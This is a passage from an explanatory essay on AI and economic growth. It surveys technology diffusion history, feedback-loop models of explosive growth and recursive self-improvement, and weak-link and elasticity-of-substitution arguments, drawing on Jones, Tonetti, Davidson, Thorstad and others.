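Brynjolfsson and colleagues use share prices to estimate the hidden investment. If a firm buys $1 million of computers and its market value rises by $3 million, they infer that it has also made valuable changes that its accounts leave out. The estimate can be too high if the rise reflects investors' over-optimism rather than useful reorganisation. After correcting for the hidden investment that goes with computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put American productivity 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. The widening gap implies that official figures understated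 growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over those 13 years, which is far too little to hide explosive growth.

### Steady growth through electricity and computing

Growth in the United States has followed a trend of roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) points out that electricity, engines, antibiotics, computers and the internet did not change this trend. In slides for a talk on the same work, he offers the pessimistic but possible explanation that growth would have slowed without these inventions.

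The simplest reading of the record is that each new technology continues the growth trend, and that AI will probably do the same. The other reading is that these technologies had large effects, but growth would have fallen without them because new ideas keep getting harder to find. Crafts's figures give the second reading some support. Computing accounted for half of the growth in American output per worker between 1974 and 1990, and for nearly three quarters between 1996 and 2001. Some of this growth would have happened without computers, because firms would have invested some of the money elsewhere.

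In *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate with the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, Matt Clancy shows how growth can stay steady even as automation spreads. Suppose machines take over 1 percent of research tasks every year, and the people who did them move to the remaining tasks. If every task also needs 1 percent more work each year, the extra staff are just enough to keep progress at its old pace. Growth speeds up only if automation accelerates or machines take over every task.

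Jones thinks it is "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but he expects this to happen slowly because of weak links, the necessary tasks that machines cannot yet do. He also expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

The 150-year trend leaves out the accelerations in the longer record, such as the industrial revolution. Besiroglu also points to several East Asian economies that grew by more than 10 percent a year while catching up with richer countries. Their growth shows that a country can build factories and retrain workers far faster than the American trend suggests. But those countries could copy technologies that already worked and buy machinery from abroad. Clancy adds that a sudden increase in intelligence did not cause any of these accelerations.

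### Shorter delays

Newer technologies have spread faster. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, with shorter lags for newer ones. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, extends the analysis to 31 technologies, including more digital and green ones, and puts the average at 41 years. Mechanical spindles, which date from 1779, had an average lag of 130 years, according to Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018). Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that differences between countries narrowed three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for earlier ones.

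These lags measure how long a technology takes to reach a country, not how long it takes to transform the economy there. Poor countries now get new technologies almost as soon as rich ones, but the gap in how much they use them has widened. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) studies this difference by estimating when a technology arrived separately from how intensively it is used. Generative AI is an extreme case of early arrival. In many countries, anyone with a web browser could use ChatGPT on the day OpenAI released it in November 2022. Redesigning a hospital or a factory around such a system takes much longer, as redesigning factories around electric motors did.

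The delay in the leading economy has also shortened. It was about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity, and computing's largest contribution came about 25 years after the microprocessor. Three cases are too few to project the next delay. David, who did the most to popularise the comparison between electricity and computing, warns against using it to predict when productivity will rise. He found that one measure of electrification grew by 26.2 percent a year between 1899 and 1914, and that a comparable measure of computerisation grew by 26.4 percent a year between 1979 and 1997, but he thinks such matches are more likely coincidences than signs of a common cause.

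### A technology that could replace workers

Steam engines, electric motors and computers replaced people in particular tasks, but none could take over most jobs or do the work of the engineers improving it. Besiroglu thinks this is why they did not accelerate growth. Earlier automation covered small parts of production and required expensive changes to the rest. An AI that could do everything a person can might take over many tasks at once, with fewer changes elsewhere. More computing power could also improve it without engineers having to redesign each machine.

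Besiroglu gave a 65 percent chance that AI able to do most or all human work would bring explosive growth for a decade or more, while Clancy gave 10 to 20 percent. They agreed that such growth would probably require automation to accelerate or become complete. Clancy doubted that either would happen, because for more than a century rising wages have encouraged firms to automate their remaining jobs, and growth has not sped up.

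The three histories cannot settle that disagreement, but they suggest which delays such an AI could shorten. It could have worked out the advantages of high-pressure steam much sooner, and it could do much of the redesign and retraining that slowed computing. It might even start new companies instead of waiting for old ones to reorganise. But in 1900, a factory owner with a thousand brilliant engineers would still have needed cheap electricity and a reason to abandon a working building. AI could give the owner that reason by making the new factory much more profitable, if someone could also supply the steel, machines and power.

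## When linked technologies speed each other up

AI might also help people produce the steel, machines and power that such a factory needs. If cheaper power and better machines then led to better AI, each improvement would bring the next one sooner. This would be a feedback loop, in which progress in one field speeds up other fields, which then speed up the first.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) worked out how strong such a loop has to be for growth to become explosive, which in their model means that the growth rate itself keeps rising. They model an innovation network, a set of research fields in which progress in one makes research in others more productive through gains called spillovers.

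### From one field to two

With a fixed number of researchers, progress in computer chips slows as further improvements get harder to find. The parameter β (beta) measures how quickly the difficulty rises. Each 1 percent increase in the computing a dollar buys lowers the growth rate of computing per dollar by β percent. If β is 0.7 and computing per dollar is growing by 10 percent a year, growth will fall to about 6 percent a year once computing per dollar has doubled, and to less than 4 percent after another doubling. To keep growth at 10 percent a year, research effort would have to grow by 7 percent a year.

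Now add software. Better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let programmers run more experiments. Let φ (phi) stand for the size of the spillover, so that each 1 percent improvement in one field raises the other's growth rate by φ percent. If research effort stays constant, the yearly percentage change in a field's growth rate is:

φ × growth of the other field − β × its own growth

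Software speeds up only if φ₁ × chip growth exceeds β₁ × software growth. Chips speed up only if φ₂ × software growth exceeds β₂ × chip growth. Multiplying these two conditions cancels the growth rates, so both fields can keep speeding up only if φ₁ × φ₂ exceeds β₁ × β₂.

Suppose β is 0.7 in both fields, so the two values multiply to 0.49. If φ is 0.8 in both directions, the spillovers multiply to 0.64, which exceeds 0.49, and growth explodes. If φ is 0.5, they multiply to 0.25, and growth slows. The table assumes that both fields start out growing at 10 percent a year.

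| Spillover in each direction | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 years | 703 years | 1,814 years |
| 0.5 | 7.4 years | 26 years | 150 years |
| 0.8 | 6.7 years | 3.6 years | 50 years |

A loop too weak to explode can still save a great deal of time. With spillovers of 0.5, ten doublings take 150 years instead of about 1,800. Stronger loops can explode, but they may take decades to do so. With spillovers of 0.8, the equations reach infinity (a mathematical singularity) after 100 years.

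A strong spillover in one direction can make up for a weak one in the other. Spillovers of 1.2 and 0.5 multiply to 0.6, which is enough in this example. But if either is zero, the other cannot make up for it.

### Chains and loops

In a one-way chain, one of the spillovers is zero. For example, better chips might speed up battery research while better batteries do nothing for chips. The growth rate of battery technology then rises until the increasing difficulty of further improvements offsets the help from chips. After that, it stays at φ/β times the growth rate of chip technology, plus the rate at which batteries would have improved without that help.

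For example, suppose φ/β is 0.4 at every link, and AI raises growth in the first field from 5 to 50 percent a year. That 45-point increase eventually adds 18 percentage points to growth at the first link, 7.2 at the second and 2.9 at the third. Patent data suggest that effects fade in a similar way along chains of narrow technologies, although patent counts and growth rates measure different things.

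If φ/β were 1.5, the chain would amplify the jump, adding 67.5 points at the next link and 101 at the one after. Growth at each link would still level off, because growth can keep accelerating only if the links form a closed loop.

AI might speed up chemistry, which might speed up batteries, which might make electric aircraft practical. This chain supports an argument for explosive growth only if it also leads back to AI. Not every technology has to be part of that loop, though. If AI and chips pushed each other to 200 percent growth a year, a field that received 0.4 of that growth would head towards an extra 80 percentage points of annual growth, even if it did nothing to speed up AI or chips.

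### Money and automation

Better technology can also speed up research by raising economic output, because people can spend some of the extra output on more research. This loop has been fairly weak because money cannot quickly produce more researchers, but if computers do the research, money can buy more chips.

Automation therefore strengthens both kinds of loop. Suppose AI does a quarter of the tasks in battery research. In a simple version of the model, 10 percent more AI labour increases that research effort by about 2.5 percent. The supply of AI labour depends on how efficiently the software runs, how much computing a dollar buys and how much people spend on computing. An increase in any of these helps every field that AI has partly automated.

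Fields also differ in how much progress they get from extra research. Davidson and colleagues estimate that doubling research effort leads to about one doubling of software efficiency but five doublings of computing per dollar. With their estimates, growth explodes if

1 × software + 5 × hardware + 0.53 × general research + 1 × production > 1

where each name stands for the share of that field's tasks that AI has automated. "General research" covers the rest of the economy's research, and "production" covers making goods and services. The sum measures how much extra AI labour results, by way of all four fields, from 1 percent more AI labour today. If the answer is more than 1 percent, the process speeds up.

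| What AI automates | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 13 percent of tasks in every field | about 1 | Roughly at the threshold |
| 17 percent of software and hardware research | about 1 | Roughly at the threshold |
| 20 percent of hardware research only | 1 | At the threshold |
| All software research, nothing else | about 1 | Roughly at the threshold |
| 15 percent of tasks in every field | 1.13 | Singularity in 16 years |
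| 20 percent of tasks in every field | 1.51 | Singularity in 9 years |
| All software research, 5 percent of everything else | 1.33 | Singularity in about 6 years |

The most surprising result is that automating about 13 percent of every field is enough to just reach the loop's threshold, as is automating all of software research alone. Hardware is the main reason the threshold for uniform automation is so low. Without hardware's contribution, it would be 40 percent.

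A smaller sum can sometimes lead to an earlier singularity. Automating all of software research and 5 percent of everything else gives a smaller sum than automating 20 percent of everything, but leads to a singularity three years sooner. This is probably because software already improves quickly and full automation speeds it up a lot at the start.

### Testing the estimates

The estimates for software and hardware draw on chess engines and Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Both have long records, but neither closely resembles the research that now produces AI.

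*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects estimates of how many times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. The central estimate for chess engines is 0.83, with a range from 0.53 to 1.12. Estimates for computer vision are about 1.2 or 1.3, and one for language models is 1.89, all with wide ranges. If the chess figure of 0.83 applied to AI, automating all of software research and 5 percent of everything else would still give a sum of 1.16. At the bottom of the chess range, the sum would be 0.86, and growth would not explode.

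The hardware estimate comes from evidence that sceptics also use. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) points out that keeping Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 took an eighteen-fold increase in research effort, because each researcher achieved less over time. He treats this as a reason to doubt that machines could improve themselves very quickly. But research effort doubled only about four times in that period, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, or roughly five times for each doubling of research. Steeply falling productivity per researcher is therefore compatible with a strong feedback loop.

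The main weakness of the hardware figure is that it attributes all the gains to research, although other things grew alongside it. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also finds about five doublings of computing per dollar for each doubling of hardware research, but warns that this counts all research inputs, including equipment and experiments. At least at first, AI could supply only the thinking, which would achieve less on its own. If the true figure is 2.5, the threshold for uniform automation rises from 13 to 20 percent, and the threshold for hardware research alone rises from 20 to 40 percent.

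The loop through the economy depends on how much people invest. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, build on the network model and assume that investment in computing and data rises 1 percent for every 1 percent rise in output. Near a singularity, this would require building computing capacity far faster than any economy ever has. The size of the economy could also limit AI spending before then. If that spending started at 1 percent of output and doubled every year while the economy grew by 3 percent a year, it would exceed total output in seven years.

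Without this loop, spending on computing would stay constant, and general research and production would drop out of the sum. Automating all of software research and 5 percent of hardware research would still give a sum of 1.25. But automating 15 percent everywhere would give only 0.90, so growth in that case explodes only if rising output pays for more computing.

### The knife-edge objection

Critics have objected that models like this give dramatic results only because of finely balanced assumptions. The Foundation for American Innovation raised this objection in 2023 against earlier models of explosive growth, in which AI replaces workers and output depends only on things an economy can accumulate, such as machines and computers. In those models, growth eventually fades if doubling the inputs slightly less than doubles output, and heads to infinity if it slightly more than doubles output.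 Economists call the balance point between these outcomes a knife-edge.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose work the Foundation criticises, reply that new ideas also add to output. Given a typical estimate of how much research adds, growth can explode even if doubling machines and computers raises output by only about 60 percent. The Foundation doubts that this estimate would hold as artificial researchers multiplied, and expects the gains from adding more of them to shrink towards zero.

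In the network model, steady exponential growth requires the sum to equal exactly 1, while any sum above 1 produces explosive growth. The long-run forecast still depends on which side of 1 the sum falls, and the estimates are far too imprecise to determine that reliably.

Over the next few decades, how far the loop is above or below the threshold for explosive growth matters more than which side it is on. In the two-field loop with β at 0.7 and growth starting at 10 percent a year, growth eventually explodes if φ is 0.71 and eventually fades if φ is 0.69. But after ten doublings, which take about 70 years in either case, growth is 10.7 percent a year with the higher φ and 9.3 percent with the lower.

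A better objection is that β and φ may not stay constant. Thorstad gives the example of a 1960 model that fitted the growth of the world's population and implied that it would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead. He similarly criticises the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent machines and supported this with the example of Alan Turing. One case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, is weak evidence about the hundredth round of improvement. Returns estimated from decades of data are better evidence, but those data also predate AI doing the research.

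### Thorstad's other doubts

Thorstad raises four other doubts. One is that sustained explosive growth is an extraordinary claim, so it needs extraordinary evidence. He is arguing against a long acceleration that takes machines as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. In the network model, several years of very fast progress require much less than this, so his argument counts more strongly against the singularity than against the years leading up to it.

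He also expects bottlenecks to slow self-improvement. When Davidson and colleagues add bottlenecks to their model, they find that growth can still explode if automation advances fast enough.

Physical limits must eventually stop any such process. Forethought very roughly estimates that, before reaching them, software could become about a trillion times more efficient and chips about a million times. If these estimates are even close, limits would not prevent a long acceleration. But the software estimate depends heavily on guesses about how far learning could improve on the human brain.

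Finally, Thorstad argues that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in performance. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues that found this pattern in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs. If intelligence grows this slowly, explosive growth in intelligence would require almost unimaginable growth in computing.

The network model avoids this problem by counting workers instead of measuring intelligence. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, even if none of them is cleverer. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this a "labour explosion" and suggests it gives a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

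But in some kinds of research, more copies are a poor substitute for greater ability. Tadepalli objects that, under standard models, enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Thorstad's doubt therefore still matters where progress depends on rare insight rather than the amount of work.

### The time each cycle takes

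AI developers have to train a new system before it can help to build the next one. Most growth models omit this delay. Ord defines the generation time as the time taken to go around this feedback loop once, and shows that a singularity is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

He illustrates this with a model that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose artificial researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if building and testing a new computer takes at least three months, no doubling can be faster than that. The first four doublings then take three years and nine months. After that, speed increases sixteen-fold every year, which would look like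 a singularity to almost everyone even though speed never becomes infinite.

Growth can keep accelerating despite a minimum generation time, because each cycle can bring a larger improvement than the last. Ord concludes that models that include these delays normally produce growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity. He doubts that anyone working on growth models literally expects infinite growth. A prediction of "a singularity in six years" is therefore best read as a sign that something the model leaves out would have to start limiting growth before then.

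Ord also questions the equations themselves. Economists usually assume that the speed of progress depends on the level of technology raised to some power. Under that assumption, anything faster than exponential growth leads to a singularity. Other plausible equations give growth that keeps accelerating without ever reaching infinity. This could happen if, for instance, each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number grew.

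Delays matter especially for hardware, which has the largest weight in the network model's condition. According to Forethought, training a leading AI system takes about three months, while fitting a new technology into chip factories and producing enough chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years. The hardware loop may therefore be stronger than the software loop but much slower to start. Forethought puts the chance of accelerating progress at about 50 percent for the software loop alone, 65 percent for chip technology alone and 75 percent for the two together. These figures are very rough and leave out obstacles such as regulation and conflict.

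### Measuring the loop in AI research

The best-studied example of such a loop is AI that helps to improve AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. At the AI developer Anthropic, the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August, according to company figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). If the August share were typical of all software research, it would contribute 0.26 to the network model's sum, and automating about 15 percent of hardware research would supply the rest.

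Cunningham and colleagues measure the loop more directly by estimating how strongly each step affects the next and multiplying the results. If the product is greater than 1, AI progress can keep accelerating without any growth in computing power or the number of human researchers. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests.

1. Tripling the efficiency of AI software raises a system's score by about 7 points.
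2. The higher score makes AI more useful in research, which increases total research effort.
3. Historically, research effort has had to triple for efficiency to triple again.

The loop sustains itself if 7 extra points are enough to triple research effort, or about 15 percent per point. To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. Even if all of this gain came from those 16 points, it would be 9 percent per point. At that rate, 7 points would less than double research effort.

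The loop therefore seems to have been too weak to sustain itself over that period, but two of the inputs are doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples every year, whereas one recent estimate is that it grows tenfold. Tenfold growth would lower the threshold to about 7 percent per point, below the estimated 9 percent. But Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate of a fourfold gain is probably much too high. If the true gain was twofold, the 9 percent estimate would drop to about 4 percent per point, which is below the threshold at either growth rate.

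They also think the loop is getting stronger. The newest systems help researchers much more than early language models did, so an average over the whole period probably understates the current effect of one more point.

Chan and colleagues ask what would happen after AI had automated all of AI research. They use estimates that each doubling of research effort brings 1.2 to 1.9 doublings of efficiency. If these returns lasted and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. This is compatible with the finding that the loop is still below the threshold, because people still do much of the work today. Chan and colleagues also say that the gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it.

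The largest uncertainty may be whether researchers will need more computing power to test each new idea as AI systems grow. If so, a fixed stock of chips could prevent an explosion in AI progress driven by software alone. Small tests already predict a good deal about large systems, but some improvements may show up only at full scale.

Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress that most models combine. Efficiency determines how much work AI gets done with a given amount of computing power, and capability determines which tasks it can do. An explosion needs both to improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, people remain the bottleneck on the tasks AI cannot do, and if only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks.

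He estimates capability from the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Each time that length doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. On his measure, where anything above 1 is fast enough, capability scores 3.45 and efficiency 1.07. When he varied the inputs across plausible ranges, both scored above 1 in 49 percent of simulations. He warns against treating this figure as the probability of an explosion, and his model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments.

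Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of simulations, and it is also the hardest to estimate. No explosions occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but they occurred in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

The network model suggests that the outcome may depend less on software than these studies imply. At the bottom of Tadepalli's range, doubling research effort yields only 0.45 doublings of efficiency. Even at that value, automating all of software research and about 11 percent of hardware research would bring the model's sum to 1. The hardware estimate and the time chip factories take to adopt new designs are therefore almost as important as the software estimates, which have received more attention.

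### Progress that stays inside AI research

An explosion in AI research would not necessarily spread to other fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI improve its own software, from broad ones that are useful elsewhere in the economy. Software is quick and easy to test, so AI can learn from its own attempts. It might become superhuman at making AI run more efficiently while improving much more slowly at, say, managing a building site. AI needs only the narrow abilities to keep improving its own software, so AI research could accelerate while economic output barely changed.

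Even narrow progress may come in spurts. Suppose running an AI system requires two processes, each costing $50, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total from $100 to $55, but making it a hundred times cheaper cuts the total only to $50.50. Progress would look explosive for a while and then nearly stop, unless AI learned to improve the other process too.

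Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. They expect it to favour fields in which AI can check its own results, such as mathematics and software, and think breakthroughs in computational chemistry are possible too. The link from AI to these fields is strong, so they could share much of the acceleration. In fields where progress depends on slow experiments or new factories, φ may be small, in which case even very fast progress in AI would add little to their growth.

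## Why one abundant input may add little to output

In the simple form of the network model, AI labour can raise research effort without limit. If AI does a quarter of the tasks in battery research, each tenfold increase in AI labour raises research effort by 78 percent. On the weak-links view, later increases would add much less, because people would still have to do the other three quarters of the tasks at their old speed.

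Shoes are the extreme case. If someone has ten left shoes and ten right shoes and buys a thousand more left shoes, they still have ten pairs.

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. If the price of one input falls by 1 percent relative to another, buyers use σ percent more of it relative to the other. For left and right shoes σ is zero, because people need them in pairs whatever each one costs. When σ is 1, the extra quantity exactly offsets the lower price, so the cheaper input keeps its share of total spending. When σ is below 1, as the weak-links argument requires, that share shrinks, and output stays finite even with an unlimited supply of one input.

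### Cost disease

In 1967, the economist William Baumol described a version of this problem, now known as cost disease. Industries that improve quickly, such as farming, often end up with a smaller share of the economy because their products become so cheap. Slower-improving industries, including many services, take up a growing share and hold back overall growth.

Suppose an economy produces manufactured goods and care, each accounting for half of output, and σ is 0.5. Factories keep doubling their output while the amount of care stays the same.

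| Goods | Care | Total output | Goods' share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 4 | 1 | 1.60 | 20% |
| 8 | 1 | 1.78 | 11% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2.00 | 0% |

The first doubling of goods raises total output by 33 percent, but the third doubling raises it by only 11 percent. Total output never more than doubles, however productive the factories become.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied this reasoning to automation. As machines get better at the tasks they already do, those tasks account for a shrinking share of output. Growth then depends on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". They also recognised that growth could explode if AI automated all production and all research.

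A related theory, the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, explains how one faulty step can ruin the value of all the others. It is named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Jones points out that the same logic could make harm arrive sooner than benefits, because someone using AI to attack the financial system needs to break only one part of it, while a new industry needs all of its parts to work.

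### Making one task free

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate how much output would rise if machines could do some tasks in unlimited amounts. The calculation is simplest when σ is 0.5.

1. Divide each task's importance by the amount of it that people and machines do. Adding up the results for all tasks gives 1 ÷ output.
2. Each task's part of that sum is the same as its share of output, *s*. A task that accounts for 2 percent of output contributes 2 percent of the sum.
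3. If the task becomes unlimited, its part falls to zero. The sum shrinks to 1 − *s* of its old value, so output rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *s*).

For any σ below 1, output rises by a factor of

(1 − *s*)^(−σ/(1−σ))

Free software would replace about 2 percent of American output. At σ = 0.5, this would make the country about 2 percent richer, while making half of all tasks free would double output and making 90 percent free would multiply it by ten. The table shows how much these results depend on σ.

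| σ | 2% of output free | One third free | Half free | 90% free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.5% | +11% | +19% | 1.8 times |
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% | +35% | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.75 | +6% | 3.4 times | 8 times | 1,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti estimate that everything people do at a computer makes up roughly one third of all inputs, assuming this work earns half of all wages. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a calculation from Jones's latest article in which cognitive labour is half of all inputs and replacing all of it raises output by 19 percent. This matches the table's figure for an elasticity of 0.2.

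These are one-off gains. A 50 percent gain spread over ten years would add about 4 percentage points a year to growth, and growth would then return to its old rate.

The formula leaves out any further work by the replaced workers. If they and their equipment could all move to the remaining tasks and be as productive as everyone else there, output would rise by a further factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *s*). At σ = 0.5, making half of all tasks free would then quadruple output instead of doubling it. Few programmers could work well as electricians straight away, so the gain would probably start near a doubling and grow as people retrained.

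The formula also leaves out research, because it is based on software's present share of output. Free software might help people invent better machines for the other 98 percent of the economy.

### How easily tasks replace each other

Nobody has measured σ for tasks directly. Economists have mostly estimated how easily machines and buildings can replace labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a review by Gechert and colleagues that puts this at about 0.3, and other studies that find 0.4 to 0.7. Those estimates partly reflect firms shifting tasks from people to machines, which makes replacement look easier, so Jones and Tonetti treat them as upper limits. They used 0.5 in January 2026 and 0.3 in March.

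They also point to the history of computing. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. But computers' share of American business income rose only from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace everything else, its share should have grown enormously.

If σ were 0.5 and people had kept using computers for the same tasks, a tenfold increase in computing relative to total output would have cut computing's share to a tenth of its previous level. The actual share fell by less than a third from its peak, presumably because people kept finding new tasks for computers. A calculation that holds the list of automated tasks fixed can therefore badly underestimate the effect of an improving technology over several decades.

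### What automation has added since 1950

In Jones and Tonetti's full model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Machines gradually take over more tasks, but every task remains necessary.

Automating a task saves almost nothing at first, because firms switch when a machine costs the same as a person. The main benefit comes from moving the work to something that improves faster. Suppose a bank replaces a clerk who costs $100 a day with software that also costs $100 a day. If the software's cost falls by 4 percent a year, and the cost of doing the work by hand would have fallen by 0.5 percent a year, the bank is saving nearly $30 a day after ten years.

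To measure how much faster, Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks machines had taken over and when. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

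Total factor productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year over this period. Jones and Tonetti divide that growth as follows.

1. General improvements, together with people getting better at their own tasks, contributed at most −0.1 percentage points a year.
2. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. They earned 35 percent of income on average, so their faster improvement added about 0.35 × 3.6, or 1.3 points.

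The gap was at least 3.2 points in every industry studied, and 9.5 points in computer manufacturing. An estimated 87 percent of productivity growth in private business since 1950 would not have happened if machines had kept improving but had never taken over another task.

These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates and on the assumption that firms tend to automate the tasks that need the most labour. If automation actually happened half as fast, the minimum gap in private business would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the data would no longer show that machines improved much faster than people.

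### Two simulated futures

To make projections, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which new ideas improve machines, better machines raise output, and part of that output pays for research. They run two simulations. In one, machines keep improving at the pace of private business as a whole. In the other, which Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", all machines improve as fast as those in computer manufacturing. Jones presented these updated figures in May 2026.

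| Simulation | Year | Yearly growth in income per person | Income compared with steady 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past pace continues | 2040 | 2.3% | 1.04 times |
| | 2060 | 2.6% | 1.15 times |
| | 2080 | 3.0% | 1.38 times |
| Moore's Law Everywhere | 2030 | 7.3% | 1.5 times |
| | 2040 | 13.0% | 3.2 times |

If the past pace continues, the outcome eventually depends on the last few tasks, and Jones and Tonetti consider three possibilities.

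- Machines eventually do everything, and growth explodes. With earlier figures, which Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarises, income became infinite after about two centuries.
- People always do 3 percent of tasks. Growth rises for decades and then falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which the model assumes people improve at their own work.
- The share of tasks that people do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Growth very slowly approaches 19 percent a year. This figure is fragile, because weakening the feedback loop by about 5 percent would cut it to 9 percent.

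The three paths are almost identical for the first 75 years, so someone living through that period could not tell from economic growth whether the last few tasks would ever be automated.

The faster simulation gives much less support to the view that weak links will prevent a take-off. At its growth rate of 13 percent a year, income doubles in less than six years. In the March version, which had slightly slower growth, income became infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always required people. But this simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.7 percent, more than twice the American trend, so its dates are not a forecast.

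Jones thinks most weak links must be removed before the large gains arrive. He gives self-driving cars as an example of a slow transformation. DARPA, the American defence agency, held a competition for them in 2005, more than 20 years ago.

### Objections to the slow forecast

An earlier version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, like their January slides, put output only 4 percent above trend in 2040. Coey (2026) responds to that version in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. He says there is nothing particularly "AI" about the model, since an economist could have assembled its parts ten years earlier. He accepts it as an account of past automation but suggests five changes for studying the future.

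*Aiming research at bottlenecks.* In the model, each new idea improves machines at every task by the same proportion. Coey is surely right that, in practice, inventors have a strong reason to work on bottlenecks, because improvements there are the most valuable. But this incentive achieves little where nobody knows how to solve the problem.

The model has a single stock of ideas, so it cannot represent AI research speeding up before other research does. Adding a separate stock for AI research would let AI improve itself and would bring in the network model's feedback loops.

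Jones and Tonetti take their figures for how research effort turns into ideas from earlier studies. But AI may change research itself by helping scientists find and combine old results or choose better experiments. If it does, those figures will be too pessimistic.

Coey proposes adding digital workers to the model as a third kind of labour that grows as companies invest in AI. The model's machines can already replace people completely at any task the machines can do, so digital workers would speed up growth only if they could do more tasks or multiply faster than ordinary machines.

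Jones and Tonetti's model assumes that either a person or a machine does the whole task, but the two could share it. If an AI assistant helps a nurse work faster, it strengthens the weak link without replacing the nurse. This could matter a good deal, because each extra percentage point of yearly improvement in people's own work adds about one point to growth. Jones and Tonetti set that improvement at 0.5 percent a year, a figure they say they chose by "introspection".

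Coey concedes that suggesting such changes is much easier than building them into a working model.

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's faster simulation. He attributes almost all of this difference to different assumptions about when robots can do general physical work as well as a typical person. He expects this around the end of the 2020s, and calculates that Jones's slower simulation implies it will happen in the 2040s or later.

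He argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when learning began to transfer from one task to another, and that Jones and Tonetti's data end too early to show the effect. He also cites METR's finding that AI can complete longer and longer tasks, and thinks the trend will extend to physical work. METR mostly measures work on computers, so the extension to physical work is his own judgement.

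Jones and Tonetti give five examples of work that people will probably still do for several decades: helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at any of these jobs that the economy needs in order to grow. For follow-on technologies, it matters which jobs are short of workers. A shortage of kindergarten teachers can limit total output without delaying a new battery, but a shortage of electricians might delay the factory that makes it.

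### Speed matters more than the elasticity

McCluskey says the slow forecast comes almost entirely from the low elasticity. The model's own arithmetic suggests that the speed of automation matters more. Suppose machines are already so good that only human tasks limit output, and machines then take over half of those tasks. The people who did them move to the other half. At σ = 0.5, output quadruples, and at σ = 0.3 it rises 2.7 times. More generally, as long as machines improve fast enough to keep their share of income steady,

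growth ≈ people's own improvement + (rate at which human tasks shrink ÷ (1 − σ))

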